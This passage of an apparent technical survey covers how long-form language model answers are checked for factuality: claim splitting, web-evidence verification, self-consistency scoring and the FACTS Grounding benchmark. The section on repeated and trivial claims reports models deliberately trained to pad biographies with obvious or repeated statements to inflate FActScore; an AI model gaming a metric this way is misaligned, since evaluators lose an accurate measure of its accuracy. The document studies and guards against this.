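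VeriScore splits text into claims and fills in names in a single step, and it extracts only verifiable claims. It defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, together with the time, place and other details needed to identify it. The model extracts claims from one marked sentence at a time, but is given up to three sentences before it and one after for context. Its instructions exclude opinions, advice, fiction, hypotheticals and personal anecdotes. In one example from the instructions, a sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett and then speculates about how NBA history might have gone, and the only claim to extract is that Garnett said the quoted words. In GPT-4's writing, the method found 2.08 claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories.

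Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments. The instructions somewhat favored VeriScore because annotators had to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to produce. The annotators also noticed that SAFE splits statements too finely. From one statement about Longwood House, it extracted four claims, that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. Factual precision gives every claim equal weight, so this one statement counts four times.

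### Testing the claims themselves

Annotators' preferences do not measure how much of the text is missing from a list of claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposed three tests that a model can run on a large scale.

1. **Entailment.** If the text is true, the claim must be true as well.
2. **Completeness.** The claims should include every checkable element of the text and leave out the rest. (Metropolitansky and Larson call this coverage, but it concerns how much of the text reaches the list, rather than how much of the subject the text covers.) A sentence about the "iconic" American flag with its 50 stars and 13 stripes has two checkable elements. A list that records only that the flag is iconic and has numerous stars and stripes misses both and includes the opinion.
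3. **Sufficient context.** The evaluator checks a claim as extracted, then checks a version with as much context as possible, and compares the results. Suppose John Smith defends government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles. The bare claim that he supports government regulations could fail because he opposes them in healthcare. By contrast, "the court" that halted the Florida recount in Bush's favor looks vague, but only one court fits, so the missing name does no harm.

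They did not test whether claims are atomic, because there is no clear point at which to stop splitting. For example, the claim that California has banned plastic bags can be split further to produce the claim that California exists.

Their own extractor, Claimify, first removes uncheckable content from each sentence. It then sets aside any sentence that is still ambiguous in context, which happened to at most 5.4% of sentences, and splits what remains into claims. They used 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot to compare it with SAFE, VeriScore and DnD, a method from *DnDScore* (2024) that splits sentences and adds context in one prompt.

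| Method | Claims tested | Entailed | Completeness (F1) | Sufficient context (Google / Bing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 83.7% | 80.6% / 80.5% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 62.5% | 78.3% / 79.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 57.3% | 78.2% / 78.7% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 56.2% | 78.4% / 78.6% |

Claimify leads VeriScore by 21 points on completeness but only about two on context, and with Bing the context difference could be due to chance. VeriScore's claims included only 56% of the checkable elements, compared with 88% for Claimify, so the lists that annotators liked so much in the earlier comparison may have left out a good deal. Metropolitansky and Larson designed both the tests and the winning method, and they used a single dataset. Still, removing Claimify's first step cut completeness to 54.4%, which suggests that much of the gain comes from deciding what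 is checkable before splitting.

### Lost conditions and reasons

Some claims repeat part of the text accurately but leave out a detail that changes the meaning. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer saying that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. SAFE extracted the fall in price without the condition. Annotators reviewed 451 claims extracted by SAFE and judged 12.7% incomplete. About half of these incomplete claims had lost a condition, and 38% contained something ambiguous. The lists of extracted claims also omitted an average of 1.24 causal or temporal links per response.

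*Integrative Decoding* (2024) uses SAFE's method to split a sentence saying that the mathematician Cédric Villani's commitment to public engagement has made him a prominent voice in science. His commitment and his prominence become separate claims, and the link between them is lost. Song and colleagues describe a similar sentence, in which a 1968 karate victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation would not show that the victory strengthened the reputation.

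One way to preserve the link between two facts is to state it as a separate claim. *VeriTrail* (2025) does this with a sentence saying that a company bought two startups as part of its expansion into healthcare. It splits the sentence into two claims, that the company bought the startups and that it did so as part of the expansion. The sentence counts as fully supported only if both claims are supported.

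VeriFact looks for such gaps after SAFE splits the text. Three models search for incomplete claims and for text that no claim covers. If any of them finds a problem, a model rewrites the claim with the missing context or adds a new claim for the missing link. On responses chosen because they often caused these problems, 22.5% of VeriFact's claims were incomplete, compared with 56.7% of SAFE's and 41.7% for the best competing method. Missing links fell from 1.22 to 0.76 per response. GPT-4o both helped find the gaps and did the scoring, which may have favored VeriFact. However, a version that used only the other two models still left 26.3% of claims incomplete.

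When annotators completed the incomplete claims by hand, the verdict changed for 24.9% of them. Fewer claims were supported and more were refuted, so a splitter that drops conditions tends to make a model look more accurate than it is.

### Keeping details attached

VeriScore keeps details such as dates and places inside the claim, so one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail. FActScore splits these details into separate claims, each of which may lose the context it needs. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to avoid both problems by using one unit for the judge to read and another for the score to count.

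TriQua records a fact as a triple and attaches any further details as qualifiers. In one of its examples, France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding overseas departments. The triple is (France, has population of, 64.5 million), and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers. The judge is given the triple and its qualifiers together and marks any part that the evidence does not support. The score counts the triple and each qualifier as separate units, so a wrong year would leave two of three units supported. Repeated units count only once. If a text says that Ronaldo won two trophies while playing for Corinthians, both facts may carry the qualifier that he played for Corinthians, but that qualifier counts as one unit.

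Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared both methods' scores with human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies. TriQua was off by about 8 points on average and VeriScore by just under 9. TriQua's error was roughly 4–10% smaller, depending on the model that ran the test. The gain comes from partial credit, since a version of TriQua that counted each fact as a whole did slightly worse than VeriScore with all five models. The human scores also count small facts, so this test favors methods that do the same, and the improvement might be smaller against another standard.

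Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, question whether most sentences need splitting. Their system first removes sentences with nothing to check. For each remaining sentence, it lists the pairs of entities that the sentence connects and treats each pair as a link in a network. If the network is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, a model checks the sentence whole. Otherwise, the model checks each pair separately but still reads the full sentence. If some pairs remain undecided, the system writes new claims about those parts and searches again.

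With GPT-4o-mini, this routing reduced the share of sentences that needed a second search from 58.6% to 21.4%, with no loss of accuracy. On a measure that combines accuracy with the share of sentences that receive a verdict, ElementCheck beat VeriScore and another system, FastFact, with each of five models, leading the better of the two by 3 to 12 points.

Part of ElementCheck's lead comes from checking more sentences. On the 2,468 sentences that all three systems checked, accuracy averaged over the three verdicts was 57.1% for ElementCheck, 51.8% for VeriScore and 48.0% for FastFact. In judging only whether a sentence was supported, ElementCheck scored 73.8% and VeriScore 74.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. ElementCheck's advantage over VeriScore therefore comes from distinguishing refuted sentences from undecided ones. The test also favors a system that works with sentences,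 because verdicts on smaller claims had to be matched back to the sentences they came from.

Every entity in the Sugeno sentence is closely connected to the method, so ElementCheck would probably check the sentence as a whole. The sentence could then get no credit if the reason it gives is unsupported.

### Two people in one biography

A biography can be wrong even when each of its claims is true, because the claims may be about different people with the same name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but it had combined the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of an American football coach, both named Dick Hanley. One man's Wikipedia page or the other's supports each claim, so the text gets a FActScore of 100%.

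Their alternative, D-FActScore, first groups claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that page alone, so one of the two dates in the Hanley biography must fail the check.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, and gave models retrieved passages that often mixed those people. Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

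| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu before the namesakes are separated and lower afterwards. The models date from 2023 and the names were chosen to cause confusion, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about how current models write about ordinary subjects. But the flaw in the scoring does not depend on the model. D-FActScore also corrects only for confusion between entities. Chiang and Lee point out that a sentence attributing Tokyo's population to the height of Mount Fuji could still pass, because both facts are true when checked separately.

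### Repeated and trivial claims

A model can also raise its factual precision by padding a text with safe statements. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, and GPT-2, a model from 2019, to write biographies full of obvious statements or repeated facts. They scored the biographies with FActScore before and after filtering the claims with their method, Core.

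| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Core selects which of the extracted claims to check. Each claim *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if Core keeps the claim and 0 if it does not. Core chooses the values of *xᵢ* that

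maximize Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse.

The condition prevents Core from keeping two claims when one already implies the other. A further condition requires a set share of the chosen claims to follow from the passages they came from. The weight measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only commonplaces about the subject, such as that the person exists or is famous:

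wᵢ = −log P(claim i | commonplaces).

"Michael Collins was a pilot" has a low weight, and the claim that he was the command module pilot on Apollo 11 in 1969 has a high one. The second entails the first, so Core keeps only the more specific claim.

Repetition can also come from the splitter. *DnDScore* found that a model that adds context to every sentence before splitting repeats the same background each time, and the extra claims about who the person is inflate the score. Removing duplicates with Core lowered that method's score by almost four percent, compared with at most two percent for the other methods. Splitting too far also creates trivial claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example of "James was born in 1998" becoming "James was born" and "1998 exists".

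Core also changes the scores of ordinary texts. It lowered Mistral's score on medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%, so scores with and without Core are not comparable.

### How large a claim should be

Small claims help an editor correct a biography, because a failed claim shows which detail to fix. Each claim must name the person it is about, and claims about people who share a name need to be checked as a group. FActScore's claims average seven words, enough for most statements about where someone was born or what post they held.

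Explanations need longer claims. Those that VeriScore extracted from answers to Reddit users' questions averaged 12 words, and many would lose their meaning if split further. A student reading about fuzzy control needs to know whether the reason given for the method's success is right, so a separate claim should state that reason. Longer claims are more often left undecided, because a search result may confirm both halves of a causal statement without mentioning the connection between them.

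A short statement that needs only one overall verdict is often best left whole. On such statements, with evidence supplied, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger found that a strong model had an F1 score of 86.2% without splitting, compared with 85.9% using the splitting method TriQua and 83.6% using VeriScore. With a smaller model, the advantage of not splitting over TriQua grew to four points. Each extra claim gives the splitter or the judge another chance to make a mistake, and one wrongly refuted claim fails the whole statement.

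An evaluator comparing models should use the same splitter and settings for all of them and remove duplicate claims before counting. Even then, two runs of the same splitter can produce different lists of claims. Filtering out trivial claims matters most when developers train a model to raise its score, because the experiments with GPT-2 show that a model can easily do this without learning anything about its subject.

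## Judging each claim against outside evidence

Once the evaluator has a list of claims, it must check which are true. Most systems turn each claim into a search query, collect passages, compare them with the claim and choose a verdict. They differ in where they search, how often they search, and whether they accept some claims without searching.

### One claim from query to verdict

In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. The verdict depends on how much of each web page the judge reads.

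VeriScore uses the claim as the search query and keeps only the snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. It found ten snippets on the right subject, but none covered the right period. One gave 17.9% growth for all mobile phones in the last quarter of 2010, and another contained a forecast of 9.8% growth in smartphone shipments for 2015. The judge concluded that there was not enough evidence.

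FaStfact opens the pages behind the links. One page had a table of yearly sales, which rose from 296.65 million phones in 2010 to 1,423.90 million in 2015. The judge calculated growth of 59%, 44%, 43%, 28% and 14% in successive years and refuted the claim because growth had not been a steady 27%. The human annotators also refuted it. The judge's reading was strict, since most people would take the claim to be about an average. But the claim is also wrong as an average, because compound growth was (1,423.90 ÷ 296.65)^(1/5) − 1, or about 37% a year.

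### Where the evidence comes from

FActScore checks every claim against a single Wikipedia article. This takes few resources, and another evaluator can repeat it with the same copy of the article. But a true detail that the article leaves out gets no credit.

Snippets can come from anywhere on the web, but they average about 24 words and often break off mid-sentence, so they may omit the date or condition that would settle a claim. Whole pages average about 7,000 words in FaStfact, which is too long for the judge to read in full, so FaStfact cuts them into chunks and uses the standard BM25 formula to pick those that best match the claim's distinctive words. FaStfact can therefore miss a passage that states the same fact in other words, and it cannot read pages behind a paywall.

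A curated list of sites, such as the one LLMpedia uses for subjects without a Wikipedia page, keeps out many unreliable pages but may also exclude the only good page on an obscure engineer. The choice of source matters less for well-documented subjects. When *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE, the number of supported claims still correlated at 0.93 with the number from the original version.

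### Two verdicts or three

Many systems allow only two verdicts. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) instruct the judge to mark a claim unsupported if any detail is "missing from or contradicted by" the evidence. A claim that the evidence doesn't settle therefore lowers the score as much as a false one. After reading the ten snippets, a judge using this rule would have marked the smartphone claim unsupported even if it had given the correct figure of 37%.

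Wan and colleagues had people annotate the claims in 400 long answers. On average, 8.1% of claims were refuted, 9.0% lacked evidence and 1.3% had conflicting evidence, so more than half of the unsupported claims were not known to be false. In biographies, 24% of claims were refuted and 11% lacked evidence, but in answers to experts' questions, only 1.4% were refuted and 5.2% lacked evidence. A low score on biographies was therefore mostly due to errors, whereas better searching might have raised the score on experts' questions.

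A third verdict separates these cases, but evaluators must still decide how to score them. FaStfact's judge labels each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, not enough evidence or unverifiable. The score drops unverifiable claims and counts all the others except "supported" against the text. Wang and colleagues treat a conflict that their system cannot resolve as undecided. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) removed undecided claims from two of its test sets, which makes a judge look better than it would on the full list. If an evaluator reports the shares of supported, refuted and undecided claims, readers can see how much the score depends on the way undecided claims are counted.

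### Searching again and again

For each claim, SAFE has a model write a search query, read the results, and write another query based on everything it has found so far. After a fixed number of rounds, a separate call produces the verdict. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts up to 13 calls for one claim: two to prepare it, five to write queries, five searches and one for the verdict. Repeated searching helps when the first results suggest a better query, but SAFE runs the same number of searches even for a well-known fact.

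In FIRE, the model decides at each step whether to give a verdict or search again, up to a limit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both systems, checking 559 claims cost $3.36 and took 4.25 hours with SAFE, while FIRE cost $0.34 and took 1.25 hours. Xie and colleagues also measured each system's F1 score for identifying false claims, which falls if the judge misses false claims or rejects true ones. FIRE did worse than SAFE on one test set (0.59 against 0.67) and slightly better on the other two (0.53 against 0.51, and 0.70 against 0.64).

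Xie and colleagues also ran FIRE without searching. With the larger GPT-4o as the judge, the F1 score fell from 0.68 to 0.57 on the first set but rose by two or three points on the other two. They suspect that those two sets consist mainly of common knowledge. If so, the results are little guide to claims on obscure subjects, where a judge is least likely to know the answer.

### FaStfact's confidence check

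FaStfact avoids some searches by having the model that extracts the claims judge them from memory at the same time. The model labels each claim supported, non-supported, irrelevant, likely supported, likely non-supported or unsure. FaStfact accepts any of the first three labels without a search if the model gave that label a high enough probability. It searches for whole pages to check all other claims.

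Wan and colleagues compared the systems with the human annotations of the 400 answers. They used a score that combines factual precision with the number of claims. Based on the annotations, the average score was 0.792.

| System | Average score | Tokens used per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 0.792 | – |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 49,622 |

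FaStfact's gap of 0.012 is small partly because its errors happened to nearly cancel out. It scored biographies 0.155 too high and the other four kinds of text between 0.025 and 0.115 too low. Its verdicts on individual claims matched the annotators' exact labels 85% of the time overall and 69% of the time in biographies. The comparison also favors FaStfact because the annotators started from its claims and verdicts and corrected them, so they may have accepted some choices they would not have made themselves.

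### One trained verifier

VeriFastScore trains a single model to extract claims from a text and judge them. For a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, runs 23 searches, and makes 23 more model calls to judge the claims. Rajendhran and colleagues instead search once per sentence and give the model the answer with all the search snippets, about 4,000 tokens in total. The model then lists every claim with its verdict in one pass. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on VeriScore's output to do this.

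VeriFastScore cut VeriScore's average time per answer from 104 seconds to 23, and the cost of searching from about 1.7 cents to 1.1 cents. Rajendhran and colleagues report a 6.6-fold speedup, though these averages imply 4.5-fold. The two tools' scores correlated at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the averages of a dozen models. Agreement on single claims was weaker. VeriFastScore gave the same verdict for 66% of VeriScore's claims and a different one for about 18%, and left out 15%.

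These figures measure agreement with another program, whose mistakes the model may have learned. The first author also read 401 claims along with the evidence and found that the model's verdict was wrong for 8.5% of them. In about three-quarters of these errors, the model wrongly marked a claim as supported, often because the evidence concerned a similar entity in a different time or place. Such errors make texts look more accurate than they are.

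### An agent that searches when unsure

EAVer trains a model to manage the whole process itself. The model lists the claims, groups those about the same entity, and rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches for the group, writes a short memo of what it found, and uses the memo to judge all the claims in the group. A biography of Michio Sugeno might need only a search or two, whereas SAFE would run up to five searches for each claim.

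To teach this behavior, Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, a large model from Anthropic, the correct verdicts and had it produce worked examples. They trained smaller models on 1,447 of these examples. Their main version uses Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The table compares the Qwen3-8B version with other systems on the answers that Wan and colleagues annotated. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, and the search counts are averages over this test and another one.

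| Method | Searches per text | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 0 | 54.3 | 89.7% |

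Of the systems that search, EAVer has the best results and runs the fewest searches, but the ranking is less reliable than it looks because the systems were partly judging different claims. Each system extracted its own claims, and its verdicts counted only where a claim resembled one on the annotators' list. EAVer's claims matched that list far better than VeriScore's did.

In the table, Claude Opus 4.8 scored within two points of EAVer and above all the older systems on macro-F1, even though it relied on memory instead of search. It still accepted 42% of the unsupported claims.

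### When the judge shares the writer's mistakes

Judging from memory is risky if the judge learned the same errors as the writer. Suppose a model learned the wrong year for Sugeno's award from its training text and writes that year in a biography. If the same model then judges the claim, it will probably be confident that the year is right, so the system will never run the search that could have exposed the mistake. In FaStfact's tests of 13 models, the confidence check settled between 58% and 78% of claims on average, so the system never checked most claims against outside evidence.

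Some evidence suggests that using confidence to limit searches does little harm to accuracy on average. When Zheng and colleagues removed EAVer's confidence rule, the number of searches rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per text and macro-F1 fell from 74.1 to 72.2. However, higher confidence did not always mean higher accuracy. On their other test set, EAVer's final verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues think medium-confidence claims often concern familiar subjects, for which a broad search returns confusing results. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

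Even a small average loss of accuracy could distort a comparison between models. If the judge shares more errors with one model than with the others, it will miss more of that model's mistakes. The evaluator can reduce the problem by using a judge from a different developer, and can estimate what remains by searching for evidence on a random sample of the claims that the judge accepted from memory.

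### Checking without outside evidence

Some methods use no outside evidence and instead ask the model the same question several times. They assume that a model will repeat a fact it has learned but give different details each time if it is guessing. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, samples several answers to one prompt and tests whether they agree with each sentence of the original answer. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, includes a very simple version that counts how often each word appears across the samples and treats rare words as a warning sign.

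Counting words penalizes a model for paraphrasing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the sampled answers by meaning instead. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the groups.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten times when Sugeno received his award. If all ten answers mean 2010, the entropy is 0. If five say 2010, three say 2009 and two say 2011, it is about 1.03, and ten different years would give 2.30. For a long text, the method splits the text into claims, has a model write a question for each claim, and measures the entropy of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only confabulations, their term for errors that are arbitrary and so tend to change between samples.

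### Claims against sentences

In February 2026, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many of these methods. Five models wrote about 500 people and 400 subjects in science and geography, producing one original text and ten samples for each. In the simplest method, the confidence in a claim or sentence s is

confidence(s) = (1/m) Σ P(yⱼ entails s),

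where y₁ to yₘ are the sampled texts and a small entailment model supplies the probabilities.

The table reports AUROC, the chance that a correct item gets a higher confidence score than an incorrect one. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the five models, using the version of each method that worked best for each model.

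| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims compared with sampled texts | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Claims turned into questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Sentences compared with sampled texts | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sentences turned into questions | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |

When the method compared text directly with the samples, checking individual claims gave better results than checking whole sentences. One likely reason is that a sentence often mixes correct and incorrect claims, so some samples agree with only part of it. A more elaborate method, which links the claims from all the samples in a network, was at most 0.01 better than direct comparison.

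The long-text version of semantic entropy turns claims into questions, which worked poorly. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The obvious question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give a different correct answer each time, which looks like uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues had better results with larger claims, so the poor results may be partly due to using very small claims.

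Five samples worked about as well as ten. Checking a text with 25 claims against five samples still takes 125 comparisons, in addition to generating the five extra texts.

The scores can also be used to edit a text. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims with the lowest confidence, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. But out of every 100 original claims, this would remove about 27 correct and 23 incorrect ones. "Correct" here means the claim agrees with a single Wikipedia article, so some claims counted as errors may be true. The scores are better for ranking claims than for estimating probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not mean a claim has an 80% chance of being correct.

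### Errors that never change

A model's samples can agree and still be wrong, because agreement shows only that the answer is stable. A model trained on many pages that repeat a misconception may repeat it every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in short quiz answers. They took a wrong answer, sampled 15 more, and called the error self-consistent if all of them meant the same thing.

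Across nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from correct answers well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.36 to 0.54. This poor result is almost inevitable, because an error that never changes has an entropy of about zero. Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they did not establish the cause.

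They also tested a method close to FaStfact's confidence check. The model judges whether its own answer is true, and the probability it gives to "True" is the score. The AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 for inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent ones, so a high score does not reliably rule out a mistake that the model has learned firmly.

A second model helps detect self-consistent errors because different models tend to make different ones. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues gave the answer to a second model and trained a small classifier on the internal activations of both. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, adding Llama-3.1-70B raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.88. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones trained on more similar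 data, or on one another's output, might share more errors.

### Stale, mistaken and machine-written sources

Outside evidence can correct a persistent error only if the evidence is right. Xie and colleagues sorted 135 of FIRE's failures and traced 30 to insufficient or inaccurate evidence, compared with 16 to wrong facts in the judge's memory. In one case, a page put the number of mammal species in the Amazon at more than 430, when the correct number was 427. Another 11 were probably not failures, because the reference verdicts seemed to be wrong.

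The web page that helped FaStfact refute the smartphone claim contains a serious error. Its table gives sales of 1.34 billion phones in 2023, but the list of highlights above the table gives shipments of 43 billion. A judge that received only the list would support a figure about 30 times too high. Rajendhran and colleagues found that a search sometimes returns one passage that supports a claim and another that contradicts it, which can reverse the verdict.

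Outdated pages can also support false claims. A page from 2022, for example, would support the claim that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. An evaluator can guard against this by putting a date in each claim and recording when each page was published. Saving the pages also helps, because the same search may return different results a few months later. Zheng and colleagues ran VeriScore on texts whose reference verdicts VeriScore had produced earlier, and it reached a macro-F1 of only 63. They used a different model as the judge, so changes in the search results are only one possible reason for the disagreement.

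A language model may also have written the evidence. SAFE, VeriFastScore and FaStfact all search the open web, which now includes a great deal of machine-written text. If a model's error appears on such a page, a search can return the page as support for the same error in a new text. For example, a search could return an article from xAI's Grokipedia as evidence for a claim by Grok, xAI's own model. Requiring two sources would not help if both pages came from the same model or one copied the other. Searching only pages saved before chatbots became common would avoid most of the problem, but it could not settle claims about recent events. The published tests of FaStfact, VeriFastScore and EAVer do not measure how often machine-written pages affect a verdict, so the size of the effect on their scores is unknown.

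## Checking faithfulness to supplied documents and cited sources

When a model writes about Michio Sugeno from memory, the evaluator can check the result against any reliable page. If the model worked from a particular text, the evaluator has to use that text. For example, if a lawyer asks a model to summarize a contract, the summary has to match that contract, whatever other contracts contain. The same applies when a model reports what it found in a web search or attaches a citation to a sentence. In these cases the evaluator needs to measure faithfulness, and may also want to measure factuality.

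Suppose a conference program misprints the year of Sugeno's award as 2011 instead of 2010. A model that copies 2011 is faithful to the program but wrong. If the model writes 2010 and cites the program, the year is correct, but the cited source doesn't support it.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, uses two verdicts to distinguish these cases. The judge first compares the claim with the cited source alone, then decides from all the evidence whether the claim is true. Evidence from other sources must not change the first verdict. A source that supports only part of a claim counts as partial support, and a page that fails to load does not count as a contradiction.

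### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding covers the simplest case, in which a model must answer from a single document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which Google launched in December 2024. People wrote its 1,719 prompts, and Google keeps 859 of them private to protect the test. Each prompt contains a document from the web, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to rely only on the document. In one prompt, the document is an article about window-cleaning robots, and the request is to explain how they work and what they mean for people who clean windows for a living. The documents average about 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000.

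The writers made sure that the document contained what each request needed, so the test doesn't measure what a model does when the answer is missing. Handling missing answers seems to be a separate skill from finding facts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 35 models and found that some were equally good at finding facts in a document but differed greatly in how often they made up answers about things that did not exist.

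Scoring begins with a check that the response answers the request, because a model could otherwise avoid errors by writing almost nothing. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply that the company faced challenges. The document would support that reply, but the reader would learn nothing from it. In the first version, three model judges checked for such evasions, and a response failed only if all three rejected it. This lenient rule lowered the models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points.

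Each judge then decides whether the response is grounded, meaning that the prompt supports every statement in it that needs support. Greetings and opinions need none. One unsupported statement fails the whole response. With *N* prompts and *J* judges, the score is

score = (1 / JN) Σⱼ Σᵢ eᵢ gᵢⱼ,

where *eᵢ* is 1 if response *i* answers the request, and *gᵢⱼ* is 1 if judge *j* finds it fully grounded.

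This rule is much stricter than factual precision, which gives credit for each supported claim. If each statement independently had a 98% chance of being faithful, a response with 20 statements would pass only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). A model could therefore score 67% even though only about 2% of its statements were unfaithful. The rule also makes long answers more likely to fail than short ones.

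The first version used three judges from different developers: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues used several because all three models were also ranked on the leaderboard, and models rated their own responses about 3% higher on average than those of other models. Averaging the judges' scores reduces this bias but does not remove it.

### What version 2 changed

Version 2 kept the prompts, revised the instructions to the judges and replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. *The FACTS Leaderboard* compares old and new judges with human labels on 320 responses. It reports precision and recall, which imply these error rates:

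| Judge | Version | Ungrounded responses it passed | Grounded responses it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 71% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 72% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 32% | 27% |

The new judges catch more ungrounded responses, but they still miss many, and GPT-5 wrongly rejects more than a quarter of the grounded ones. People considered 79% of these responses grounded, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash would have passed 77% and GPT-5 64%, for an average of 70%. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model stays within its document.

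In results Google DeepMind (2025) announced on December 9, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%. The margins of error are two to three points, so the order of second, third and fourth place means little, especially since two of those three models are also the judges. The latest leading score found is GPT-5.2's 76.17%, which Mikhail Doroshenko reported in a newsletter on March 25, 2026.

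When version 1 launched, the top score was 83.6%, from an early release of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The lower scores on version 2 are more likely due to stricter judges than to worse models. Scores from other laboratories also need to be compared with care. *Thomson* (2026), for example, reports a run of FACTS Grounding judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its scores are not comparable with either version of the leaderboard.

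A single pass or fail for the whole response gives a developer little idea of what to fix. For systems that retrieve passages before answering, *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (Choi, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting the question into parts and the answer into claims. It then reports two scores, the share of the question's parts that the answer addresses and the share of the answer's claims that the passages support. An evasive answer to a question about third-quarter revenue would score low on the first and high on the second.

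### Citation precision and citation recall

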